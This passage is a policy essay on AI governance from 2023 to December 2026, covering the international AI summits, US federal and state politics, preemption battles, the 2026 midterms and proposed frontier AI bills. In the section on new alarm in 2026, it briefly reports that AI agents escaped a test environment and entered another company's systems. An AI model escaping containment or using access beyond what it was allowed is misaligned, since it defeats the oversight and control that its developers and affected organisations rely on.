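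PauseAI, a campaign group that wants an international halt to the development of the most powerful models, says its main goal at the time was to get one government to organise such a summit, and points out that Britain announced one five weeks after the group's first protest. That is weak evidence of influence, since Sunak had met the heads of the leading laboratories in May and the extinction statement had come out about a week before the announcement. The summit took place, but no pause followed. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on the post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* rated the wording "maybe B+", thought the list of signatories very good, and hoped that enforceable treaties would follow.

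The summit's most durable result was the AI Safety Institute. Sunak's government had set up a £100 million taskforce on frontier AI earlier in 2023 and used the summit to turn it into the institute. In a statement published by the UK Parliament, a minister called it the first in the world and said its job was to build the government's own capacity to test advanced models and research their safety. The taskforce already had staff and money, and the change needed no new law, so in Kingdon's terms the proposal was ready before the window opened. The institute continued after Sunak's government lost office in July 2024, and the next government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

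The same minister listed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by Yoshua Bengio. Its successors were published as the International AI Safety Report. On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies, again voluntarily, that governments should help test models before and after release.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea hosted the second summit jointly with Britain and added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, agreeing to work on common thresholds for severe AI risks. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement.

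The day before the summit opened, 25 researchers, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, asked governments in the journal *Science* for binding rules that would tighten automatically as AI passed set levels of capability. The summit instead produced the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed by 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, defining the level of risk it considered intolerable and explaining how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

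As written, this last promise is close to a conditional pause, but the company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has crossed it. The deadline had some effect. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit, and xAI released a draft as the summit began. Several other signatories missed the date without penalty. A column in Foreign Policy describes enforcement of the Seoul commitments as "shaky at best".

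Anthropic and OpenAI had already published similar policies in 2023, and Britain had encouraged companies to do so before the Bletchley summit. The organisers of the Seoul summit then spread the practice from two or three laboratories to much of the industry. In 2025 California legally required the largest developers to publish such a framework, which is much easier to ask of companies that have already promised to do it.

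### Paris, February 2025

France postponed the third summit from November 2024 to February 2025 and named it the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to attract investment and show that Europe could build AI, and he announced €109 billion in funding, mostly from private sources. PauseAI complained that the organisers had dropped "safety" from the title and made safety one of five tracks. It also objected to the summit's leader, Anne Bouverot, who had compared worries about AI safety with the Y2K scare over computer clocks. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, also says the summits turned from safety to adoption in Paris.

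Safety advocates had hoped that the Paris summit would review the companies' progress since Seoul and develop the common thresholds further. Instead, JD Vance, who had been vice president for three weeks, told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and said that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety".

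About 60 countries and organisations, including France, China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Washington gave no detailed reason, though Vance's speech left little doubt that it objected to governance as such. Better drafting might have won over Britain, but after the change of administration in Washington, it is doubtful that any host could have got the United States to sign a strong safety text.

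### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series held in a developing country, and the hosts wanted to discuss access to computing power, economic development and the spread of useful applications. More than 80 countries endorsed the closing declaration, this time including the United States. The head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that the administration still totally rejected global governance of AI, but the US could sign because the declaration was voluntary and committed it to very little. Companies separately made voluntary promises to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages.

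Around the time of the Delhi summit, civil society groups were gathering scientists to agree on "red lines" for unacceptable dangers such as bioterrorism, according to *Do AI summits work?* (2026) from Chatham House, a London think tank. The summit's declaration contains no red lines. Chatham House sees more promise in splitting the work among smaller gatherings, such as the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, where scientists from many countries, including China, can meet without national prestige at stake.

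The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to help shape it. Preparatory events in the months before will be open to civil society. Judging by Bletchley, outsiders can still influence the summit's text at those events. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

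### Leicht's case against expecting governance from summits

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, thinks the difficulty goes deeper than the choice of host. In March 2025, seven weeks after the Paris summit, he argued in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that governments are very unlikely to agree on meaningful rules for advanced AI before it arrives. American companies build most frontier models, so an agreement without the United States would mean little. But Washington can regulate those companies at home and gains hardly anything from other countries' promises. Countries that joined a Chinese-led process would risk losing access to American chips and models. Verification would also have drawbacks for both great powers, because inspectors might need to see model weights and training runs that they guard as secrets.

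Leicht argues that a treaty takes years to negotiate, and that governments keep changing their minds in that time about what kind of issue AI is. Talks may start among officials worried about deepfakes and copyright and end among heads of government who are worried about military advantage and have no reason to honour the earlier compromises. Leicht's example is the EU's AI Act, which almost failed once national leaders took an interest.

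The act did eventually pass, but the EU, unlike an international summit, has institutions that can finish a law after the political mood has changed.

Leicht expects a series of narrow deals, each in response to a particular shock, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or an arms race that has become too expensive for the countries leading it. The precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which became possible only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the Americans had little need of more warships. Researchers at Chatham House also think that durable governance may emerge only from a crisis. Leicht therefore wants advocates to keep simple proposals "in the drawer", designed so that leaders in a late-night meeting can adopt one part without the rest. Leicht also wants officials in countries that might mediate, such as Switzerland, Qatar or India, to learn enough about AI to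 be useful when a deal becomes possible.

Shortly before the New Delhi summit, Leicht's *What AI Summits Are For* proposed a more modest purpose for the series. Countries that do not build frontier models know far less about what is coming than countries that do, and they can use a summit to close that gap and bargain over access to technology. The results would be trade deals and national plans. An advocate who accepts this would spend the two days in Geneva briefing ministers instead of working on the communiqué.

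### The United Nations and the US–China talks

The UN has tried to supply the permanence that the summits lack. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts to report every year on the evidence about AI without prescribing policy. Unlike the summits, neither depends on finding a willing host with its own theme. The first Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026 and drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). However, the lack of American support weakens the UN effort. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members, and Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, see that summer's international meetings as evidence that the United States and China are moving apart.

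Yet the two powers were also talking to each other directly. In May, Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi's state visit to Washington in September, each government published its own list of results. Both lists include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a further meeting by or in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) refers only to "AI".

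How the channel would work matters more than its name. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

The accounts of the November meeting in Shenzhen are harder to reconcile. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked that AI remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim a day later in a television interview, covered in AsiaOne's *Trump,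 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" the technology makes, then that no major military operation should begin without a human. The second rule is much narrower than the first because it would leave smaller strikes to machines.

Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Voice of America reported that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. By contrast, when President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments put it in writing.

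These talks partly match Leicht's forecast. The agreements are narrow, and the leaders of the two countries that matter most made them without the rest of the world. But the agreements came out of a state visit and an annual economic meeting, and no catastrophe forced them. Scheduled meetings evidently still help produce agreements, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

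### Did the summits keep safety on the agenda or use up attention?

Defenders of the series credit it with keeping governments and companies working on AI safety when no crisis compelled them to. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues count the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul company commitments and the scientific report among its early achievements. They attribute these partly to the regular schedule, and want to replace the series' improvised structure with a more formal one. They have a stake in the series, since Bengio is a co-author and organisers of earlier summits contributed to the research. After Bletchley, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) argued that the relationships formed there might matter as much as the commitments. Many of the ministers for digital policy were the first in their countries to hold the job, and were meeting their counterparts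 for the first time.

Critics say the summits used up effort and goodwill and produced nothing enforceable. Csernatoni (2024), writing for Carnegie, thought the combination of summits, declarations and voluntary promises often looked like "governance spectacle". Such spectacle can do harm if politicians come away believing they have dealt with the problem.

This would be a serious loss, though, only if the summits had displaced something better. No major government was offering a binding treaty in 2023, and Congress failed to legislate for reasons unrelated to the summits. Advocates more likely lost some staff time, which matters to a small organisation but is a limited loss.

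The defenders are right about the first two summits but have a weaker case for the next two. Paris and New Delhi kept AI in front of heads of government, but safety was a minor theme at both. The early
 achievements that lasted were those the next host could not cancel: an institute with its own budget, a report with its own chair, and policies that companies had already published. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) favours this sort of distributed cooperation over a central authority, arguing that nothing else can keep up with the technology. Ministers in Seoul left common risk thresholds for later meetings to work out, so progress depended on the next hosts, and those in Paris and New Delhi did not take the thresholds up.

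## How the US window narrowed in 2025 and reopened in 2026

When Vance spoke at the Paris summit, his government had already undone its predecessor's main AI policy. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, which ended the reporting duties for developers of the largest models. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make those duties permanent, but had not finalized it before the revocation.

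The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, so advocates had six months' warning that their window would close on inauguration day if Trump won. The reversal came from a change in who held office. The problem stream does not explain it, because AI was more capable than in 2023 and Americans were about as uneasy about it.

### From safety to the race with China

Three days later Trump signed a second order. It gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan and had them review everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

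The companies were also changing their requests. Axios, which saw OpenAI's memo to the White House in March 2025, noted that the leading AI firms had stopped asking for regulation and now talked about growth and beating China. OpenAI wanted the federal government to override state AI laws, sort export rules into tiers, let developers train on copyrighted material, invest in infrastructure and use more AI itself. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, also suggested that companies could volunteer their models for testing by a remodelled AI Safety Institute and get protection from state laws in return. Altman, who had asked a Senate committee for a licensing agency in May 2023, told another in May 2025 that making companies get approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for American leadership.

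Lehane explained the change by saying, "Our work stream is intersecting with where the administration is going." The companies may have wanted the rules they had asked for, but a company that fits its requests to whoever holds power will support regulation when it looks likely and drop the subject when it doesn't. Its support is therefore least useful to advocates when regulation looks unlikely, which is when they most need it.

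In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its staff would still test models by agreement with companies, concentrating on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. They would also assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign rules that burdened American firms. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The firm expects the new Congress to ask how the center's mission has changed and whether it still has the staff and independence to do its work. The center is easy to redirect because no statute establishes it, but it has outlasted the executive order that surrounded its creation, probably because the companies had some use for it.

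The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, with more than 90 recommended actions grouped under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Under the plan, federal officials would consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding. But the plan also called for testing frontier models for national-security risks, research on how to interpret and control AI systems, and screening of synthetic DNA orders. In 2025, advocates could still get a hearing for frontier safety proposals by presenting them as security or reliability measures, but proposals that restricted developers had almost no chance.

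### A window for preemption

People who wanted fewer rules also had a policy window. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, according to McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash*. AI companies complained of a patchwork of conflicting laws and wanted Congress to stop states from enforcing them. Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress. The problem, policy, and political streams all looked ready.

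In May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republican leaders were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bill pass the Senate with a simple majority. Reconciliation bills have to deal with the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which has a law protecting musicians against AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with exemptions. She then abandoned it because she thought it did too little to protect children and artists. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

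Opposition to the ban was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz and other supporters joined the majority once the deal with Blackburn had collapsed and they could no longer win. Still, people who seldom agree had opposed the ban, including attorneys general of both parties, Republican governors and child-safety groups. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also opposed it and asked for a federal transparency standard. The ban's sponsors wanted states to give up laws they already had and offered no national rules in exchange.

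Late in 2025 House Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress reliably passes. Trump publicly backed the idea, but the leaders gave up in early December.

On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so he used it to put pressure on states. He directed the attorney general to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found onerous. States with listed laws risked losing some broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override state AI rules, except those on child safety. The White House released the resulting framework in March 2026. According to McGuire, it focused on preemption and supported targeted federal measures to protect children.

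Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the plainest case for preemption in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI* (2026). He argues that experience with other digital technologies shows that a regulatory patchwork is costly and confusing, and that a federal AI law will help consumers and industry only if it replaces state rules. This is partly persuasive, since a model is the same in every state. But it depends on having a federal law to replace those rules, and neither of the 2025 attempts at preemption in Congress offered one for frontier AI.

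Preemption failed in Congress even though its supporters had the presidency, majorities in both chambers, and could attach it to two bills that were almost certain to pass. The difficulty of getting legislation through Congress had also helped opponents of a federal safety law since 2023. Meanwhile, legislators in California and New York passed safety laws for frontier developers in 2025. For most of that year, an advocate with a finished bill had a better chance in those states than in Congress.

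### The bargain of June 2026

The fights over preemption gave safety advocates something to trade. If companies badly wanted one national law, they might accept federal audits in exchange, much as the barge industry accepted a fuel tax to get its new lock. On 4 June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft along these lines, called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described it as one of a growing number of frameworks on Capitol Hill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the 269-page draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would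 preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that it would also write existing federal programmes into law. A later president could not cancel those programmes without Congress.

Labour unions and consumer advocates objected to the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By the following week a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a party split between members who wanted to compromise and those who wanted sweeping rules.

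House Democrats also had a panel working on the AI policies they would take up if they won the midterm elections. In June 2026 they had a good chance of controlling the House seven months later, so they had reason to think three years without state laws was too much to concede. The barge companies had faced a cost that rose with every year of delay, but the Democrats could expect better terms by waiting. Obernolte's side had no way to make them hurry.

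### New alarm, from April to September 2026

By then events had begun to change how politicians saw the problem. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Citing a leap in the model's ability to hack software, it gave access only to selected organisations, which could use the model to secure their own systems. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

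The restriction probably mattered more in Washington than the exact size of the jump. ChatGPT had let senators see what AI could write, whereas with Mythos a leading developer was keeping its own product off general sale because it considered it too dangerous. McGuire points out that no law required the developer or its competitors to do this. Trump's officials had also kept cyberattacks on the short list of dangers when they renamed the Safety Institute, so they did not need persuading that cyberattacks were the government's business.

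In July OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. This request is smaller and easier for a politician to grant than the immediate pause that signatories of the 2023 letter had demanded, which was flatly refused.

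Amodei called for a slowdown in September, in an essay arguing that AI was outpacing the measures meant to keep it safe. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed, and Hassabis also backed the call. Altman promised to match Amodei's commitment to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, according to Giella (2026) in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. OpenAI also published an essay that month.

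Some on the left distrusted the companies' calls to slow down. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI were spending their investors' money so fast that the real reason could be finances rather than safety. They also asked why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws. A company could have both motives. The record of 2023 to 2025 is a better reason for caution than guesses about motive, because the companies had asked for regulation once before and stopped when the government changed.

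### The rush before the midterms

All this came too late in the year for Congress. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window before the midterms was "essentially shut", although a few senators were still trying. One was John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana. His AI Emergency Button Act would have required developers to build in a way for humans to shut a system down, and the companies, not the government, would have controlled the switch.

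Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without debate unless a senator objects. He told Everett and Gold that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably in the weeks after them. The Senate blocked his bill. Unanimous consent saves weeks of floor time but works only for bills that no senator opposes, and by September 2026 hardly any AI bills met that condition.

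On the same day, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI than before, though perhaps not quickly. By the end of the month, according to *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026), the only measure with a plausible chance of passing was a weak one on the electricity costs of AI.

The attempt failed because Kennedy lacked time on the Senate floor, even though attention was high and he had a text ready. A focusing event in late summer of an election year leaves Congress a few working weeks, and a bill that has not been through committee by then is unlikely to pass. The July incident and the September essays would have helped a sponsor more if they had come in February.

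### President Trump's change of tone

Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, two days before Kennedy's attempt. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China. His position changed considerably in those seven or eight weeks, in the run-up to an election in which AI was unpopular.

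The president was much less flexible about binding rules. Three days after the election he offered to work with states that wanted to get rich by embracing AI. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful handling but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". A series of technology outages had just disrupted email, banking and air travel. Officials found no evidence of a cyberattack, and Vance said that the administration did not expect a crisis but had to be prepared for everything.

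Trump now accepts that AI poses a problem government should manage, but he still rejects most of the proposed remedies. In Kingdon's terms, he has moved in the problem stream. Advocates can use that, because an official who admits a problem has to explain why he refuses to act on it, but they would be mistaken to count him as a supporter.

### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. By the start of December they held at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and led the Senate 56 to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. The winning candidates for governor in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where developers are building many data centres, had taken a hard line against the centres (PBS News, *Opposition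 to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026).

In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a similar share in its own exit poll, and large majorities against having a data centre nearby. Opponents of data centres also won 39 of 41 local ballot measures on the issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

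Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. In an NBC poll in October, only 3 per cent of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. The two NBC results are compatible, since people often call an issue important when asked about it directly, even if they would not have raised it themselves. Christian Britschgi also reports in Reason that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. He thinks this is because Republican candidates had turned against data centres too, so the issue no longer distinguished the parties. It could also be that Democrats in difficult races were more likely to try the theme.

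Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day counted as "AI boosters" on its own scorecard. Without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats, this is weak evidence that supporting AI hurt candidates, because Republicans in general scored as more favourable to data centres. The article also found the two parties close together on AI safety and regulation. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that industry-funded political groups also had trouble turning their spending into victories.

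AI clearly mattered to voters in 2026 in a way it had not in 2023, but Trump and his party were unpopular on almost everything, and no single issue accounts for a result this lopsided. Voters' concerns about AI were also mostly about electricity bills and construction near their homes, so the result is a much stronger mandate for action on data centres than for tests for biological weapons or loss of control. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, cites its own poll in which 81 per cent of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety, but the poll didn't measure how many would vote on that issue.

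The risk for safety advocates is that Congress could pass a popular law on electricity prices, and members could then feel that they had dealt with AI. But the issue has also brought AI to the attention of politicians who ignored it before, and some of them will listen to a second proposal.

### Bills and committees for the new Congress

The new Congress meets in January 2027, a scheduled window, and Democrats have many proposals for it. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) and Giella describe several:

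- the AI Kill Switch Act, by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, which would make developers of the most powerful systems keep a means of shutting them down and let three senior federal officials intervene if a system is causing harm;
- the Stop Rogue AI Act, also bipartisan, under which NIST would write standards for identifying AI agents, monitoring them and revoking their access;
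- bills that Trahan plans, on evaluation of leading models by independent experts and on companies' liability for harm;
- an independent agency to police AI companies, which Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, proposed during his campaign.

Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has a frontier AI framework of her own. Chuck Schumer has named energy costs among his priorities.

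These bills are more specific than anything Congress had in 2023, and several have Republican sponsors. But the lawmakers who wrote them disagree about the remedy, and so do technologists. Bill Gates said the discussion of kill switches shows how little some people understand the technology, and he wants mandatory monitoring instead. Specialists were just as divided over Clinton's health plan, but a health system needs most of its parts at once, whereas some of the AI bills could pass separately. Congress could require shutdown mechanisms this year and settle liability later.

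Democrats also have to decide who will write the law. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported on 20 November a proposal for a special Senate committee on AI. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a similar panel, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. Chris Van Hollen, who wanted a joint committee of both chambers, challenged Schumer for the Senate leadership and lost on 1 December. Lau and colleagues note that Schumer has not said where he stands.

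This seemingly petty dispute may determine how quickly AI policy moves. A special committee would provide a permanent forum and staff for AI issues, but it would take months to set up.

Democratic chairs will be able to hold hearings, demand documents and make executives testify under oath without the president's approval. WilmerHale advises AI companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what the companies tell Congress and regulators. Companies could therefore start to face consequences for breaking promises that carried no penalty in 2023. State governments may also act before Congress does, with new Democratic attorneys general in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas.

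Chip export controls had a separate opening at the federal level. In November, according to Lau and colleagues, a scandal over Nvidia's chip sales to China and its chief executive's ties to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset led members of both parties to seek stricter controls in the year-end defence bill. The administration had agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company. That decision is hard to reconcile with the argument that the US could not adopt safety rules because of the race with China. The scandal created a specific problem with a familiar solution, and the defence bill offered a way to pass it, whereas frontier AI safety rules still have no such bill.

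### Amodei's plan and the veto

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined legislation for the leading laboratories. They would have to assess the risks of their models, let outsiders test them and accept evaluators working inside the company. The government could block training runs it judged too risky. A laboratory that built a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

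Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company wants rules that would hold back its competitors. The charge is worth taking seriously because a large laboratory can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a small one. But the waiting period and the power to block training would bind Anthropic as much as any other company, and would most restrict whichever company was ahead. Politically, Sacks's reaction matters more than whether he is right, because he has influence with Trump, whose signature Amodei needs.

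Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. They need four Republican senators even to get a bill past a filibuster, a delaying tactic that takes 60 senators to end.

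Democrats could get around this by putting AI rules into a bill that has to pass every year, as Republicans tried to do with preemption. The president would then have to accept the rules or veto the whole bill. A crisis could also change enough Republican minds. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, mentioned both possibilities to Reuters and thought legislation was much more likely than people expect. Democrats could also offer Trump something he wants. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards light rules aimed at the main concerns.

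Preemption is the obvious thing to offer, because the White House has sought it since 2025. A bargain like the one Obernolte and Trahan proposed may therefore return, on better terms for safety advocates, because Democrats will now draft the bill. But Democrats may refuse again, having just won an election in which their voters wanted more regulation. As of early December, they were still making the case for acting at all. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reported their argument that AI is developing too fast for Congress to wait.

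The federal window for hearings, investigations and narrow bills with Republican sponsors is wider than at any time since 2023, but the window for a law as strong as Amodei's is still mostly closed. The three streams at the three dates compare as follows.

| Stream | Mid-2023 | Mid-2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | ChatGPT has made AI vivid, but politicians disagree about whether the danger is lost jobs, fakes or extinction | Federal officials worry mainly about losing to China and about a patchwork of state laws | Hacking by AI systems, loss of control and the electricity costs of data centres; voters care most about the last |
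| Policy | Licensing and rules for particular uses compete; little is ready for frontier AI beyond voluntary promises | Preemption is drafted and ready; federal safety work consists largely of voluntary testing; some states have detailed bills | Drafted bills on shutdown and AI agents, plans for outside testing and liability, and Amodei's outline; no agreement on which to choose or on preemption |
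| Politics | A willing president, a divided Congress and company heads who ask for rules | A president and Congress opposed to new safety rules; companies that want preemption; senators and governors of both parties who defend state laws | A Democratic Congress about to take office, company heads asking for rules again, and a president who accepts "guardrails" but can veto any bill |

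## The case for pushing now

Some advocates think the time to seek binding rules on frontier AI is now, even if the odds are poor. Their argument rests on four premises:

- AI systems that could cause a catastrophe may arrive within a few years;
- later policy windows may open too late, or not at all;
- adequate proposals already exist;
- legislators can amend an imperfect law.

If these claims are true, advocates should put most of their effort into passing something soon rather than doing more research or waiting for better conditions. People and organizations with very different interests have made this argument, including the head of a small Washington non-profit and one of the largest AI companies.

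### Moving money from research to advocacy

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which drafted a model AI safety law and lobbied Congress for it. In *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a seven-post series on the forum LessWrong, he estimates that there are three AI governance researchers for every advocate, and calls this ratio backwards. He thinks researchers have largely finished the necessary work of building the field, and that the remaining task is to change companies' incentives, because executives take most of the profit from releasing a model early and bear little of the harm if it turns out to be dangerous. At a minimum, he wants companies to get a second opinion before releasing a billion-dollar model, whether from an insurer, an auditor, a regulator or a safety researcher with whistleblower protection.

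Green-Lowe's main reason for pushing now is the time it takes to turn a bill into working rules. In May 2025 he estimated that Congress would need at least six to nine months to pass even a bill with passionate support in both parties. The responsible agency would then need several months to hire staff and several more to write detailed rules, and companies would have a few more to comply. He considered October 2027, 29 months after the bill's introduction, an optimistic date for working rules. On the same schedule, a bill introduced in January 2027 would start to constrain companies in about June 2029. His estimate of October 2027 moved to 2030 if advocates first had to spend three years building a movement.

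His reply to Leicht's view that advocates moved too early is that he doesn't expect the opposition to be any weaker later. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists. Most of them would have had jobs without any AI safety bill, and at least one would notice such a bill whenever it appeared. He also thinks people learn advocacy mainly by doing it, so a movement gains little skill by waiting.

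Green-Lowe had an obvious stake, since the series opened with an appeal for donations to CAIP, whose funders dropped it. He was less single-minded than the title of his fourth post, "Shift Resources to Advocacy Now", suggests. In the discussion afterward, he described CAIP's strategy as mainly getting a bill ready and preparing for a crisis. CAIP also asked Congress to pass the bill immediately, though he was not especially optimistic that it would. Pushing a bill now evidently involves much of the same work as preparing one for later.

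### Political will as the bottleneck

In mid-2026 the head of a French think tank on AI safety published an essay with a similar conclusion but a different diagnosis. Green-Lowe wanted more people asking for laws, whereas the essay argues that most policymakers have never had a serious conversation about the danger, and that political will is now scarcer than ideas. As evidence, it cites how little companies do of what researchers already recommend. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave its highest score, 35 per cent, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every good practice in the industry would score 59 per cent. The gap between the two scores supports the essay's point, although the 59 per cent ceiling also suggests that more research is needed.

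Most of the essay's survey evidence concerns what people say in public. In the essay's own search of the 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, fewer than 1 per cent mentioned existential risk, though a reader who counted loss of control more broadly got about 7 per cent. Forty members of the US Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI, and that number had doubled roughly every five and a half months since early 2023. But the essay counts only about three who had gone much further: Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal and Bernie Sanders, all of whom had introduced bills. In YouGov polls, the share of people expecting AI to harm society rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025, but in Gallup polls only about 1 per cent named AI as the country's most important problem.

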